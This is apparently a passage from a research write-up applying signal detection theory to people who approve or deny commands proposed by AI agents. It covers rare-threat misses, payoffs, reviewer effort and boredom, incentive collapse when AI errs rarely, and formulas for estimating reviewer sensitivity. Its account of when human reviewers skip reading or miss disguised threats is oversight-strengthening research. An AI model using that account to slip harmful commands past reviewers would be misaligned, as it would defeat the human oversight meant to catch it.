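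Flatness does not explain why people in Zheng's experiment followed unequal payoffs less closely than unequal odds. Winterfeldt and Edwards thought it might also explain why frequencies move the criterion more than payoffs do, since changing the frequencies can change the shape of the curve. But in Zheng's experiment, the expected points with unequal payoffs were, at every criterion, exactly twice those with the unequal odds as participants understood them. The curve for unequal payoffs was therefore steeper in points and equally steep in percentage terms. The wish to be right fits the result better, though flatness may explain why people stop short of the best criterion in both cases.

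The curve is steep in some cases. When 2% of commands are threats and both kinds of error count equally, a reviewer who earns a point for each correct decision would lose about a fifth of the possible total by staying at the midpoint. The optimal criterion here is more than two and a half standard deviations from the midpoint, and the reviewer would soon notice the points lost by blocking so many safe commands.

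Raising the stakes helps by increasing the amount of money a misplaced criterion costs. If a researcher multiplies every payoff by 10, the loss is 10 times as large but is still the same percentage of the maximum. Winterfeldt and Edwards think the amount of money matters more than the percentage, and they mention an experiment in which up to $10 depended on a single response.

A flat curve also gives people little reason to keep the criterion steady. Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 2 but the criterion drifts up and down from one command to the next. The drift adds mistakes of both kinds, so the formula gives a d' that is too low. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated that enough drift to reduce the measured d' from 2 to 1.4 would lower the expected payoff by less than 10%. Zheng and colleagues found that measured sensitivity fell when payoffs or odds favoured one side, though it fell less with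 payoffs than with odds. A drop in d' after a change of payoffs may therefore come from an unsteady criterion rather than from people becoming worse at recognising the signal.

### Searching for rare targets

The best-known evidence on threat frequency comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other items, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%. This is the rare-target effect, also called the low-prevalence effect.

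Miss rates alone cannot explain the effect, because a person searching for a weapon may miss it for different reasons. They may see a suspicious object but require more evidence before calling it a weapon, or they may stop looking before they reach it. The simple theory leaves out the second possibility, which in command approval would mean approving a long script after reading only the first few lines. If people miss more targets because they stop early, but raise no fewer false alarms, the usual formulas will give both a lower d' and a higher criterion.

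Most of the evidence suggests that people miss rare targets because their criterion rises. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched for targets that appeared on 40% to 60% of trials in one condition and 1% to 30% in the other. Rarity raised the criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology. (These are standard deviations of the studies' results, not units of c.) The average difference in sensitivity was 0.13 on the same scale, and the data were consistent with no difference. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* likewise attributes the effect in moving displays to how much evidence people require rather than to stopping early.

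The figure of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. The researchers also identified about 140 suitable comparisons but could get the necessary data for fewer than half. Still, there is little doubt about the direction of the shift. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers.

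Feedback after every trial made the shift larger. When targets are rare, people mostly learn that they were right to say "no", so they come to expect another "no". In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead begin to count more borderline cases as members of the rare category. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. Command approval often provides little feedback too, since a programmer who approves a command that quietly copies a password may never find out.

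Targets in real searches can be much rarer than the 2% to 5% typical of these experiments. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied such rare targets in 2014 using data from *Airport Scanner*, a mobile game in which players look for banned items in luggage. The game had so many players that even very rare items appeared often enough to study, and players were most likely to miss the rarest ones. These detection rates show how serious the problem is, but not whether the misses come from the players' criterion, their sensitivity or early stopping.

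### Using payoffs against rarity

If rarity raises the criterion, penalizing misses more heavily should lower it again. Vidhya Navalpakkam, Christof Koch and Pietro Perona tested this in 2009 by varying both the frequency of targets and the rewards and penalties for finding or missing them. Larger rewards for finding a rare target restored the detection rate. They concluded that people maximize their expected reward once the calculation allows for how people value the amounts. Ackermann and Landy later found that people follow the payoffs less closely than this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also reports that reward reduces the rare-target effect, in a task where people looked for several targets at once.

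Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets occasionally gave people a short run of trials with frequent targets and feedback, then returned them to rare targets without feedback. It also increased false alarms, as a lower criterion would. False feedback that makes people think they are missing more targets than they are can also reduce the effect, presumably by changing how often they expect a target.

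### Malicious emails

Sorting emails is perhaps the most similar task to approving commands that psychologists have studied. Most emails are harmless, but a few are phishing attempts, which try to trick the reader into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. In a 2018 study by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock, people handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, where attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The search experiments suggest that a higher criterion was responsible, though less careful reading would also let more attacks through.

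Many phishing tests contain a much higher share of attacks than a real inbox. Participants in *It’s the deceiver and the receiver* sorted 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, the researchers told people that some of the 40 emails were phishing and asked them to rate each from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". Using equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails is an efficient way to estimate d', but the detection rate from such a test is a poor guide to how many attacks the same people would catch at work, where they expect hardly any.

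In 2016, Casey Canfield, Baruch Fischhoff and Alex Davis tested judgement and action separately by asking people whether emails were phishing and how they would respond to them. They calculated sensitivity and the criterion for each task, and performance differed between the two. People who expected worse consequences from a mistake were less willing to treat emails as genuine, as the payoff formula predicts. Adding the question "Do you think this command is dangerous?" to a study of command approval could show whether reviewers approve threats they have recognised.

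### What to expect from a study's payoffs

Zheng's results can roughly predict how reviewers will behave under a study's rules. The formula for the optimal criterion adds a shift for threat frequency to a shift for costs. The predictions in the table below add three quarters of the first shift to one third of the second, assuming a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 who knows the threat frequency. For example, with 34% threats and a cost ratio of 10, the frequency shift is 0.44 and the cost shift is −1.54. The predicted criterion is 0.33 − 0.51 = −0.18, compared with an optimum of −1.09.

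| Threat frequency | Cost ratio | Optimal H | Optimal F | Predicted H | Predicted F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1 | 62% | 12% | 66% | 14% |
| 34% | 10 | 97% | 63% | 82% | 28% |
| 2% | 1 | 3% | under 0.1% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 50 | 78% | 23% | 37% | 3% |

Making a miss 10 times as costly raises the predicted detection rate by 16 points, from 66% to 82%, instead of the 35 points the formula gives. In the bottom row, the costs and the rarity of threats cancel out in the formula, but people respond more to the rarity, so the predicted reviewer catches only 37% of threats, about half the optimal rate. This reviewer is too reluctant to deny commands, even though a criterion closer to the midpoint would be easier to reach and more profitable.

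The predictions in the bottom two rows are the least certain, because Zheng and colleagues tested ratios of 3 to 1 but nothing as extreme as 50 to 1. Navalpakkam's results suggest that large rewards can do better. A researcher who needs an accurate prediction should measure the shift in a pilot study with the same commands and payoffs.

Payoffs have even less effect on the overlap between threats and safe commands. A larger penalty for misses can lead a reviewer to deny `npm run analyze` more often, but it doesn't help them know which script the command will run. More practice with rare targets may not help either. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test images that contained a target did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. Payment could raise a reviewer's d' only by changing what they do before deciding, for instance by getting them to read the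 script.

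## Finding out whether payment changes effort or only the criterion

Reading a script before deciding takes time, so payoffs affect both whether a reviewer reads a command and how much evidence the reviewer requires before denying it. A larger penalty for misses can therefore raise d' as well as lower the criterion.

### When reading is worth the time

Suppose that reading a command always reveals whether it is a threat, and that a reviewer who doesn't read approves everything and catches nothing. Reading then improves the outcome only when the command is a threat, which happens with probability p. It is worthwhile when:

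p × (gain from a catch) > cost of reading

The gain from a catch is the difference between the payoffs for catching a threat and missing it. If reading a command takes 20 seconds and the reviewer's time is worth $15 an hour, each command costs about 8 cents to read. When one command in 50 is a threat, the reviewer has to read 50 commands on average to catch one, so reading is worthwhile only if the gain is more than about $4.20. When one in 1,000 is a threat, the gain must be more than about $83. In the scalex.dev game, where about a third of the commands were threats, 25 cents would be enough.

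Reviewers usually miss some threats when they read commands in full and catch some when they only glance. If reading catches 80% of threats and a glance catches 30%, reading a command in full adds only half as much as it would if reading caught every threat and a glance caught none. At one threat in 50 commands, a catch must then be worth about $8.30 to justify reading in full.

A reviewer can also deny commands without reading them. If one command in 50 is a threat and a false denial costs less than about 8.5 cents, denying every command unread is cheaper than reading them all, no matter how much a miss costs.

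The decision to read depends on the size of the payoffs as well as the cost ratio. If one item in 50 is a threat, 20 seconds of reading is justified when a catch is worth $10 but not when it is worth $1, even though multiplying every payoff by 10 leaves β unchanged.

Small differences between people can have large effects near the threshold. If a catch is worth $4.17, a reviewer who needs 19 seconds to read each command should read every one, and a reviewer who needs 21 seconds should read none. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a more general model of workers who decide how much to check an AI's output, and similarly finds that arbitrarily small differences in their ability to verify it can lead to sharply different behaviour. So an average detection rate of 50% could come from a group in which half the reviewers catch nearly everything and the rest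 almost nothing.

### Experiments with bonuses

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to people who receive advice from an AI. A person who wants the highest payoff should accept the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than a certain margin. That margin is the cost of the effort divided by the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. If the effort costs the equivalent of 1 penny and a right answer pays 6 pence more than a wrong one, the margin is about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 75% of the time should then accept the advice of an AI that is right only 60% of the time.

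To test whether payment could change this, the researchers asked 180 people to identify the objects in 30 distorted images within five minutes. Participants saw the AI's answer and confidence level, then chose either to accept the answer or to identify the object themselves. Each of the three payment schemes had 60 participants and paid a fixed £1 plus up to £1.80.

| Scheme | Pay for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy | Images completed |
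|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Fixed bonus | 3p, plus 3p for solving it themselves | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer, and that fall is large enough to be significant under any reasonable test. Accuracy barely changed. The paper reports the accuracy differences as statistically significant, but its tests seem to overstate the evidence. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary t-test on a difference of that size would give a t of about 0.5, while the paper reports 5.04. Significance requires about 2. The targeted bonus did better on the images that people usually judge more accurately than the AI, where accuracy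 rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. This result is more promising, but groups of 60 are too small to establish a gain of that size.

Some people seem to have collected the fixed bonus without doing the work. Participants offered this bonus chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% under the scheme without a bonus. Some of these matches must be honest agreement, but the participants with the fixed bonus also completed the most images, which would be surprising if they were thinking harder. Several wrote that they chose to solve images just for the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. A command-approval study that paid people for opening each script could have the same problem, since people can open a script without reading it.

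In a Google DeepMind study, a bonus for accuracy made people slower but not more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, paid online workers by the hour to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. One group worked alone, another saw the search results and quotations that an AI fact-checker had found, and a third also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict. In the bonus version of each condition, workers earned an extra hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

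The analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. With the bonus, accuracy went from 67.3% to 68.9% for people working alone and from 73.3% to 72.4% for those who saw the evidence. Those who also saw the verdict scored 69.8% without the bonus and slightly less with it. None of these changes was statistically significant.

Jain and colleagues also looked at the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong. They defined over-reliance as the drop in accuracy on these sentences among people who saw the AI's output, compared with people who worked alone. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance. People working alone improved from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus, but those who saw the verdict still did significantly worse, and the estimated gap was larger with the bonus than without it. People who saw only the evidence showed no over-reliance with or without the bonus.

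Under-reliance means getting a sentence wrong when the AI got it right. Without the bonus, people who saw the verdict did this on about 14% of the sentences the AI got right. The bonus did not detectably change the difference between their accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed either, so there is no sign that under-reliance changed much.

The payment terms may explain why the bonus did so little. Workers on an hourly wage lose no money by reading slowly, and the instructions already told them to spend more time on fewer sentences. The 80% target was also hard to reach, and the surest way to improve the odds was to stop early. Someone who gets 69% of ratings right has about a 40% chance of reaching the target on six ratings, but only a 14% chance on fourteen, a typical hour's work.

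In an earlier study, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues did find that over-reliance fell as the bonus for doing the task properly rose. They conclude that over-reliance is partly "a strategic choice". The two results are compatible if extra effort improved the answers in one task but not in the other. Holstein and colleagues summarize research on online work that found payment for performance raises quality only in tasks where effort makes a difference.

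Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether knowing about a bonus mattered. Their 192 participants answered four hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with help from an AI whose initial answer was right on three of the four. Everyone earned £18.16 and could win another £6, but the researchers told only half of them about the bonus. Knowing about it had no significant effect on accuracy or on the probability participants gave to the AI's answer.

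This is weak evidence that payment doesn't matter, because the £6 did not depend on answering correctly. Participants won it only if an AI that imitated their way of asking questions improved its accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on 72 other questions. They had little way of knowing how to achieve this, and nobody won. The researchers also replaced anyone who spent less than two minutes per question on average, which removed the people with the most room to try harder.

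None of these papers reports sensitivity and the criterion separately for each payment group, so they cannot show which of the two the payments changed. In the DeepMind study and the two experiments with bonuses for using or questioning an AI, the AI was also wrong much more often than one time in 50, and careful checking is harder to motivate with payments when mistakes are rare.

### Paying people to check a reliable AI

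Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that the pay needed to keep a person checking an AI rises as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company might respond by relying on the AI alone, delaying its adoption, or even choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

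The reasoning resembles the reading-cost model, with the AI's error rate in place of the threat frequency. Suppose a company pays a worker for every correct output, and checking one output takes about 8 cents' worth of effort. If the AI is wrong one time in 50 and a worker who checks finds every error, checking raises the share of correct outputs from 98% to 100%. Checking is then worth the worker's effort only if each correct output pays at least about $4.20, and the company pays this amount even for the 49 in 50 outputs that needed no correction. If the AI is wrong one time in 1,000, the required payment rises to about $83 per output.

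In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version. When pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated rules, such as a bonus for reaching a certain accuracy, may slow the growth, but the necessary pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

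The proof assumes that workers know the AI's error rate and care only about their pay and effort. The employer cannot observe effort, and pay can depend only on whether the final outputs are correct. Pay also cannot fall below zero, which rules out large fines.

Restricting what pay can depend on makes a large difference. If the employer knew which outputs the AI had got wrong, it could pay only for errors caught, at $4.20 each. With one error in 50 outputs, that averages about 8 cents per output, the same as the cost of the effort. A company often doesn't know which real commands are threats, but a researcher who plants the threats in a study does. The paradox is therefore more of a problem for paying reviewers at work than for paying participants in an experiment.

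Yin and colleagues propose using planted errors in the workplace too. The employer would make the AI wrong on a small share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for each of these they get right. The incentive to check then depends on the bonus and the share of planted tasks, so it remains even if the AI almost never errs on its own. In their model, workers choose their effort before they know which tasks are planted, so in practice the planted errors must look like real ones.

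All of this is theoretical, since Yin and colleagues' experiments are simulations with no human workers. They use existing survey and protein data and assume a relationship between effort and accuracy. Real people may check carefully out of pride or fear of blame, which would reduce the pay needed. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) does offer some evidence for the underlying behaviour, finding that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

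Bastani and Cachon suggest that an AI with predictable weaknesses would be cheaper to oversee, because people could concentrate on the tasks it is likely to get wrong. In command approval, for example, they might read scripts that contact outside servers but approve `git status` without checking it.

### Telling criterion, effort and boredom apart

Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 2 and a criterion at the midpoint catches 84% of threats. After a change of payoffs, or late in a session, the detection rate falls to 60%. The table shows three possible reasons, with the values of d' and c that a researcher would calculate from the detection and false-alarm rates.

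| What the reviewer does | Detection rate (H) | False-denial rate (F) | Measured d' | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Requires more evidence | 60% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Reads every command less carefully | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Approves 29% of commands unread | 60% | 11% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A reviewer who starts requiring more evidence before denying a command stays on the same ROC curve, while one who starts reading carelessly moves to a lower curve. Skipping commands lowers the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by the same proportion, because the reviewer never denies an unread command. The signal-detection formulas then give a lower sensitivity and a higher criterion, even though the reviewer judges the commands they do read exactly as before. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, make this point about people who stop watching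 for a signal because they are daydreaming or looking away.

Reading times can help identify skipping. A reviewer who approves a 40-line script in one second has not read it, and someone who skips commands will have a cluster of these very fast approvals among others of normal length. If reviewers read carelessly instead, most times should get shorter. If only the criterion has changed, times should stay roughly the same, although decisions close to the criterion may take longer. Time alone is not enough, because the workers in the DeepMind study slowed down without becoming more accurate. Longer times are needed to show that payment changed effort, and a higher d' is also needed to show that the effort was useful.

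Another check is whether reviewers miss blatant threats. A stricter criterion mostly affects commands that look mildly suspicious, so a reviewer who is still reading should catch nearly all the blatant ones, while someone who skips commands will miss blatant and subtle threats alike. Vigilance researchers use the same idea when they plot detection against signal strength and separately estimate lapses, meaning how often people fail to respond at all. Klein and Feltmate describe a large data set in which an apparent loss of sensitivity turned out, under this method, to be a rise in lapses.

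These comparisons need enough false denials to measure. Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend shifting people's initial criterion, for instance through the rewards, so that they start with more false alarms. Researchers can also get more false denials by including safe items that look dangerous. In an experiment by Thomson and colleagues, recounted by Klein and Feltmate, people watched a stream of words and looked for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included both animals without four legs and ordinary objects. Sensitivity seemed to fall over time when the researchers counted every word, but not when they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals. The objects were so easy to reject that including them hid a change of criterion. In an oversight study, safe commands that look alarming, such as `rm -rf dist/`, could serve the same purpose as the other animals.

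Boredom can produce the pattern in any row of the table, so a researcher has to look at when the change happens. If the pay doesn't justify the effort of reading commands, people may skip them from the start, or as soon as they realise how rare threats are. Bored reviewers begin well and get worse. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, detection fell markedly after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention made no difference. If a break restores detection while the payoffs stay the same, boredom or fatigue is the likelier explanation.

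A decline within a session may not be due to boredom, though. People often start out expecting too many targets, then raise their criterion as they learn how rare targets are. An analysis of 30 studies found this to be a major reason for the falling detection rate, and it could also explain the decline over long approval sessions. Telling participants the threat frequency in advance, or giving them practice at the true frequency, would reduce this problem.

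Vigilance researchers also disagree about why detection declines over time. Reviews in the 1970s mostly attributed the decline to a change in the criterion, while a later analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell too. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a more recent view that motivation and effort lead people to adopt a stricter criterion. If that view is right, a bonus could prevent the decline without making anyone better at telling threats from safe commands.

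Comparing payment groups from the first few minutes onwards would help. If reading times and d' differ immediately, payment has changed how people approach the task. If the groups start alike and then diverge, payment is probably delaying boredom.

A researcher can also multiply every payoff by 10 for a randomly chosen half of the participants. Larger stakes may bring people's criterion closer to the optimum, which would only move them along the same ROC curve. If they spend longer reading and reach a higher curve, the larger payoffs have increased their effort.

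## Estimating ability from the rates a study reports

A reader can often calculate sensitivity from a paper that doesn't report it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 datasets on people who received advice from an AI. When the advice contradicted a person's first judgement, people rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. If wrong advice is treated as the threat, H is 80% and F is 66%, so d' is 0.43 and c is −0.63. People mostly kept their first answer and could barely tell good advice from bad, so the 80% alone would make their oversight look better than it was.

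### Finding both rates

Papers report false denials in several forms. If a paper gives the share of all decisions that were correct, A, along with the detection rate and the threat frequency, then:

F = 1 − (A − pH)/(1 − p)

The reviewer who denied 15 of 20 threats and 16 of 80 safe commands made 79% of decisions correctly, so F is 1 − (0.79 − 0.15)/0.8, or 20%. If the paper instead reports D, the share of all commands that reviewers denied, then F = (D − pH)/(1 − p).

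Some writers use "false positive rate" for the share of denials that were mistaken, so the reader should check how a study defines it. For this reviewer that share is 16 out of 31, or 52%, and using it as F would lower the estimated d' from 1.52 to 0.63. The reader should also check which answer the researchers count as "yes". In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, a hit means accepting a theme that is present, while in command approval a hit means denying a threat. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of c but leaves d' unchanged.

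An estimate from so few commands is imprecise. The standard error of d' is approximately the square root of:

H(1 − H)/(n φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(m φ(z(F))²)

Here n is the number of threats, m is the number of safe commands and φ is the height of the bell curve, which is NORM.S.DIST(x, FALSE) in a spreadsheet. For this reviewer the two terms are 0.093 and 0.026, so the standard error is 0.34 and the 95% interval for d' runs from about 0.8 to 2.2. Almost 80% of the uncertainty comes from the 20 threats, so adding safe commands would help little. The standard error of c is half as large, which gives an interval from −0.25 to 0.42, so the data don't establish whether this reviewer leaned towards approving or denying.

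The formula treats every decision as independent. When 20 people each judge 20 threats, their 400 decisions contain less information than 400 decisions by different people, because each person's decisions share that person's ability and criterion. Researchers with the raw data can allow for this by bootstrapping. They draw participants at random with replacement, recalculate d', repeat a few thousand times and take the range of the middle 95% of the results. A reader with only the totals should assume that the true interval is wider than the one the formula gives.

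### Rates of 0% and 100%

If the reviewer had caught all 20 threats, z(H) would be infinite, and so would d'. A perfect score on 20 threats is probably partly luck, so researchers adjust it. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 each to the number of threats and the number of safe commands. H becomes 20.5/21, or 97.6%, F becomes 16.5/81, or 20.4%, and d' is 2.81. The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of threats, and doesn't change rates between 0% and 100%. Here it gives almost the same d', 2.80.

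Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the rules by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of ability, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d', while the 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate it. Both rules gave poor estimates when the simulated observer nearly always gave the same answer. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d' of 0.56. The theory is symmetrical, so the same error would arise for a lenient reviewer who catches 5% of threats and denies 0.4% of safe commands.

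The log-linear rule can overstate d' when threats are much rarer than safe commands. Stanislaw and Todorov note that when the detection and false-alarm rates are both 0%, most researchers take d' to be 0. But if a reviewer approves all 20 threats and all 80 safe commands, the log-linear rule changes those rates to 2.4% and 0.6%, which gives a d' of 0.52.

Corrections also can't recover differences that a ceiling has hidden. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, rather than people, accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models caught between 99% and 100% of the errors, however detailed the accompanying account of how the recommendation had been checked. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The researchers attribute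 this to a shift in its criterion. If that model caught all 57 errors in each condition, the log-linear rule would cap its corrected hit rate at 99.1%, and its estimated d' would fall from 2.2 to 0.7 even if its true sensitivity had not changed.

### When false denials are missing

Many papers report only the detection rate. If a study reports that reviewers caught 30% of threats but not how often they denied safe commands, for example, a reader can still try a range of plausible false-denial rates and see what ability each would imply.

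| Assumed false-denial rate (F) | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

These reviewers could be fairly skilled or little better than chance. If they do no worse than chance, F is at most 30%, and d' is 0 when F is 30%. d' has no firm upper limit, and a false-denial rate of 0.1% would imply a d' of 2.57. Sampling error adds less uncertainty than the missing false-denial rate. If the 30% came from 100 people who saw one threat each, the uncertainty in H would move each d' in the table by only about a quarter of a unit in either direction.

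The criterion is positive in every row, and would be for any F below 70%. These reviewers therefore leaned towards approval, even though their ability is unknown.

Other details in a paper can narrow the range. If participants approved at least 95% of all commands and 2% of the commands were threats, F can be at most 4.5%, so d' is at least 1.17. A report of no false denials is less informative than it looks, because with 40 safe commands the true rate could still be as high as 7%, which would put d' at 0.94.

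### Pooled rates and individual reviewers

Most papers report rates for a whole group, and pooling can make the group look less able than its members. If half the reviewers are lenient and half are strict, but all have a d' of 2, the pooled rates can give a d' below 2.

| Group | Criterion (c) | H | F | d' from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient half | 1 | 50% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Strict half | −1 | 98% | 50% | 2.0 |
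| Everyone pooled | 0 | 74% | 26% | 1.3 |

The pooled figures don't describe any reviewer's performance. Both halves lie on the same ROC curve, but the curve bulges upwards, so the average of two points on it falls below the curve. A reviewer with a d' of 2 and a false-denial rate of 26% would catch 91% of threats, compared with the pooled 74%.

This can distort comparisons between payment schemes. If a bonus led both halves to put their criterion at the midpoint, the pooled rates would become 84% and 16%, and the pooled d' would rise from 1.3 to 2.0. The bonus would appear to have improved people's ability, when it had only made their criteria more alike. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling data only from people with similar sensitivity and bias. Averaging each person's d' avoids the problem if each person has judged enough threats.

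When each reviewer has judged only a few threats, a hierarchical model is better. It gives each reviewer their own d' and criterion, and assumes that these values follow bell curves across the population. The model estimates the population averages, the spread and the individual values together, which pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the average. Suppose reviewers' d' values average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one reviewer's own answers give a d' of 3, with a standard error of 0.5. Because the standard deviation and standard error are equal, the model weights the average and the reviewer's own result equally, and estimates this reviewer's d' at about 2.5.

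Standard software can fit the model as a multilevel probit regression. If x is ½ for a threat and −½ for a safe command, the probability that a reviewer denies the command is Φ(d'x − c), which reproduces the usual formulas for H and F. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) recommends models of this kind and supplies R code for them. The model needs no correction for reviewers who score 0% or 100%. It can also include a term for each command, which matters if a few unusual threats account for most of the misses.

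Even this model can't estimate individual ability when each participant sees only one threat, because every participant's detection rate is then 0% or 100%. With 50 safe commands each, the log-linear rule would give a d' of 1.66 to someone who approves everything and 3.01 to someone who denies only the threat. The group average is also uncertain. If 30% of participants catch their threat, each may have had a 30% chance, or 30% of them may catch it every time and the rest never. These cases can't be distinguished with one threat per participant, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how much people differ. Assuming that z(H) varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, rather than not at all, lowers the estimated average d' by about 0.2.

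### Unequal curves and confidence ratings

Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, checked the assumption of equally wide curves in 11 datasets in which people reported whether they saw a faint target. Using confidence ratings, they found that the curve for trials with a target was on average 1.52 times as wide as the curve for trials without one. They compared d' with d_a, a measure that allows for unequal widths:

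d_a = μ/√((1 + σ²)/2)

Here μ is the distance between the peaks and σ is the width of the target curve, both measured in standard deviations of the other curve. When σ is 1, d_a equals d'. In these datasets d' averaged 1.85 and d_a averaged 1.43. The overestimate from d' was larger for people who required more evidence before saying yes.

Researchers can estimate σ from confidence ratings. Suppose reviewers rate each command "certainly safe", "probably safe", "probably dangerous" or "certainly dangerous". The researcher first counts only "certainly dangerous" as a denial and calculates H and F, then repeats the calculation counting "probably dangerous" too, and finally "probably safe" as well. The table shows the results for an invented reviewer whose threat curve is 1.5 times as wide as the safe curve, with peaks 1.5 apart.

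| Ratings counted as denials | F | H | d' from this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly dangerous | 1% | 29% | 1.78 |
| Certainly or probably dangerous | 20% | 67% | 1.28 |
| All but certainly safe | 50% | 84% | 1.00 |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row, yet d' falls from 1.78 to 1.00 as the reviewer applies a stricter criterion and flags more commands. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with slope 1/σ, here 0.67, and height μ/σ at z(F) = 0, here 1. The slope and height give a single d_a of 1.18 for all three rows. The area under the full ROC curve is Φ(d_a/√2), or 80%, which is how often the reviewer would pick out the threat from a pair of commands, one a threat and one safe.

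A researcher who changes the payoffs is trying to move the criterion, so this drift in d' can easily look like an effect on ability. In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein repeatedly ran a memory experiment in which two conditions differed only in how readily people said they recognised an item. At the usual significance threshold, a valid measure should show a false difference in memory about 5% of the time. Of the four measures they tested, only d_a did. Larger studies don't solve the problem, because in earlier simulations measures based on a single pair of rates showed false differences more often as samples grew, up to 100% of the time.

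When ratings are available, d_a or the area under the curve should therefore replace d', especially when comparing groups with different false-denial rates. When only one pair of rates is available, d' is still much better than the detection rate alone. Mickes et al. (2014) found that d' worked "surprisingly well" for police lineups, and far better than dividing the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones. A reader can also test how much the assumption of equally wide curves matters. If the threat curve in the invented 30% study were 1.5 times as wide as the safe curve, the range of 0.32 to 1.80 for d' would become 0.04 to 1.21 for d_a.

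Researchers without ratings may be able to use response times instead, if they assume that faster answers reflect stronger evidence. In the visual experiments, Miyoshi and colleagues got an average d_a of 1.36 this way, close to the 1.43 from ratings. The assumption is doubtful for command approval, because someone who approves a command very quickly may not have read it.

### Mixed difficulty, known tricks and disputed labels

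A study that mixes blatant and disguised threats can produce the same drift in d'. Suppose half the threats have a d' of 3 and half a d' of 0.5. A reviewer who denies 1% of safe commands catches 39% of the threats, which gives a d' of 2.05. If the same reviewer denies 31% of safe commands, the detection rate rises to 75% but d' falls to 1.17. Pratte et al. (2010) show how averaging over easy and hard items distorts ROC curves in memory research. Reporting a detection rate for each threat, or at least for each level of difficulty, lets readers see the mixture.

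For some threats, suspicion may be all or nothing. A reviewer either knows that `npm run analyze` can run any script in the project or sees it as an ordinary command. Suppose a share k of threats use tricks that reviewers know, and reviewers deny all of these but deny the rest at the same rate as safe commands. Then H = k + (1 − k)F, and the ROC curve is a straight line.

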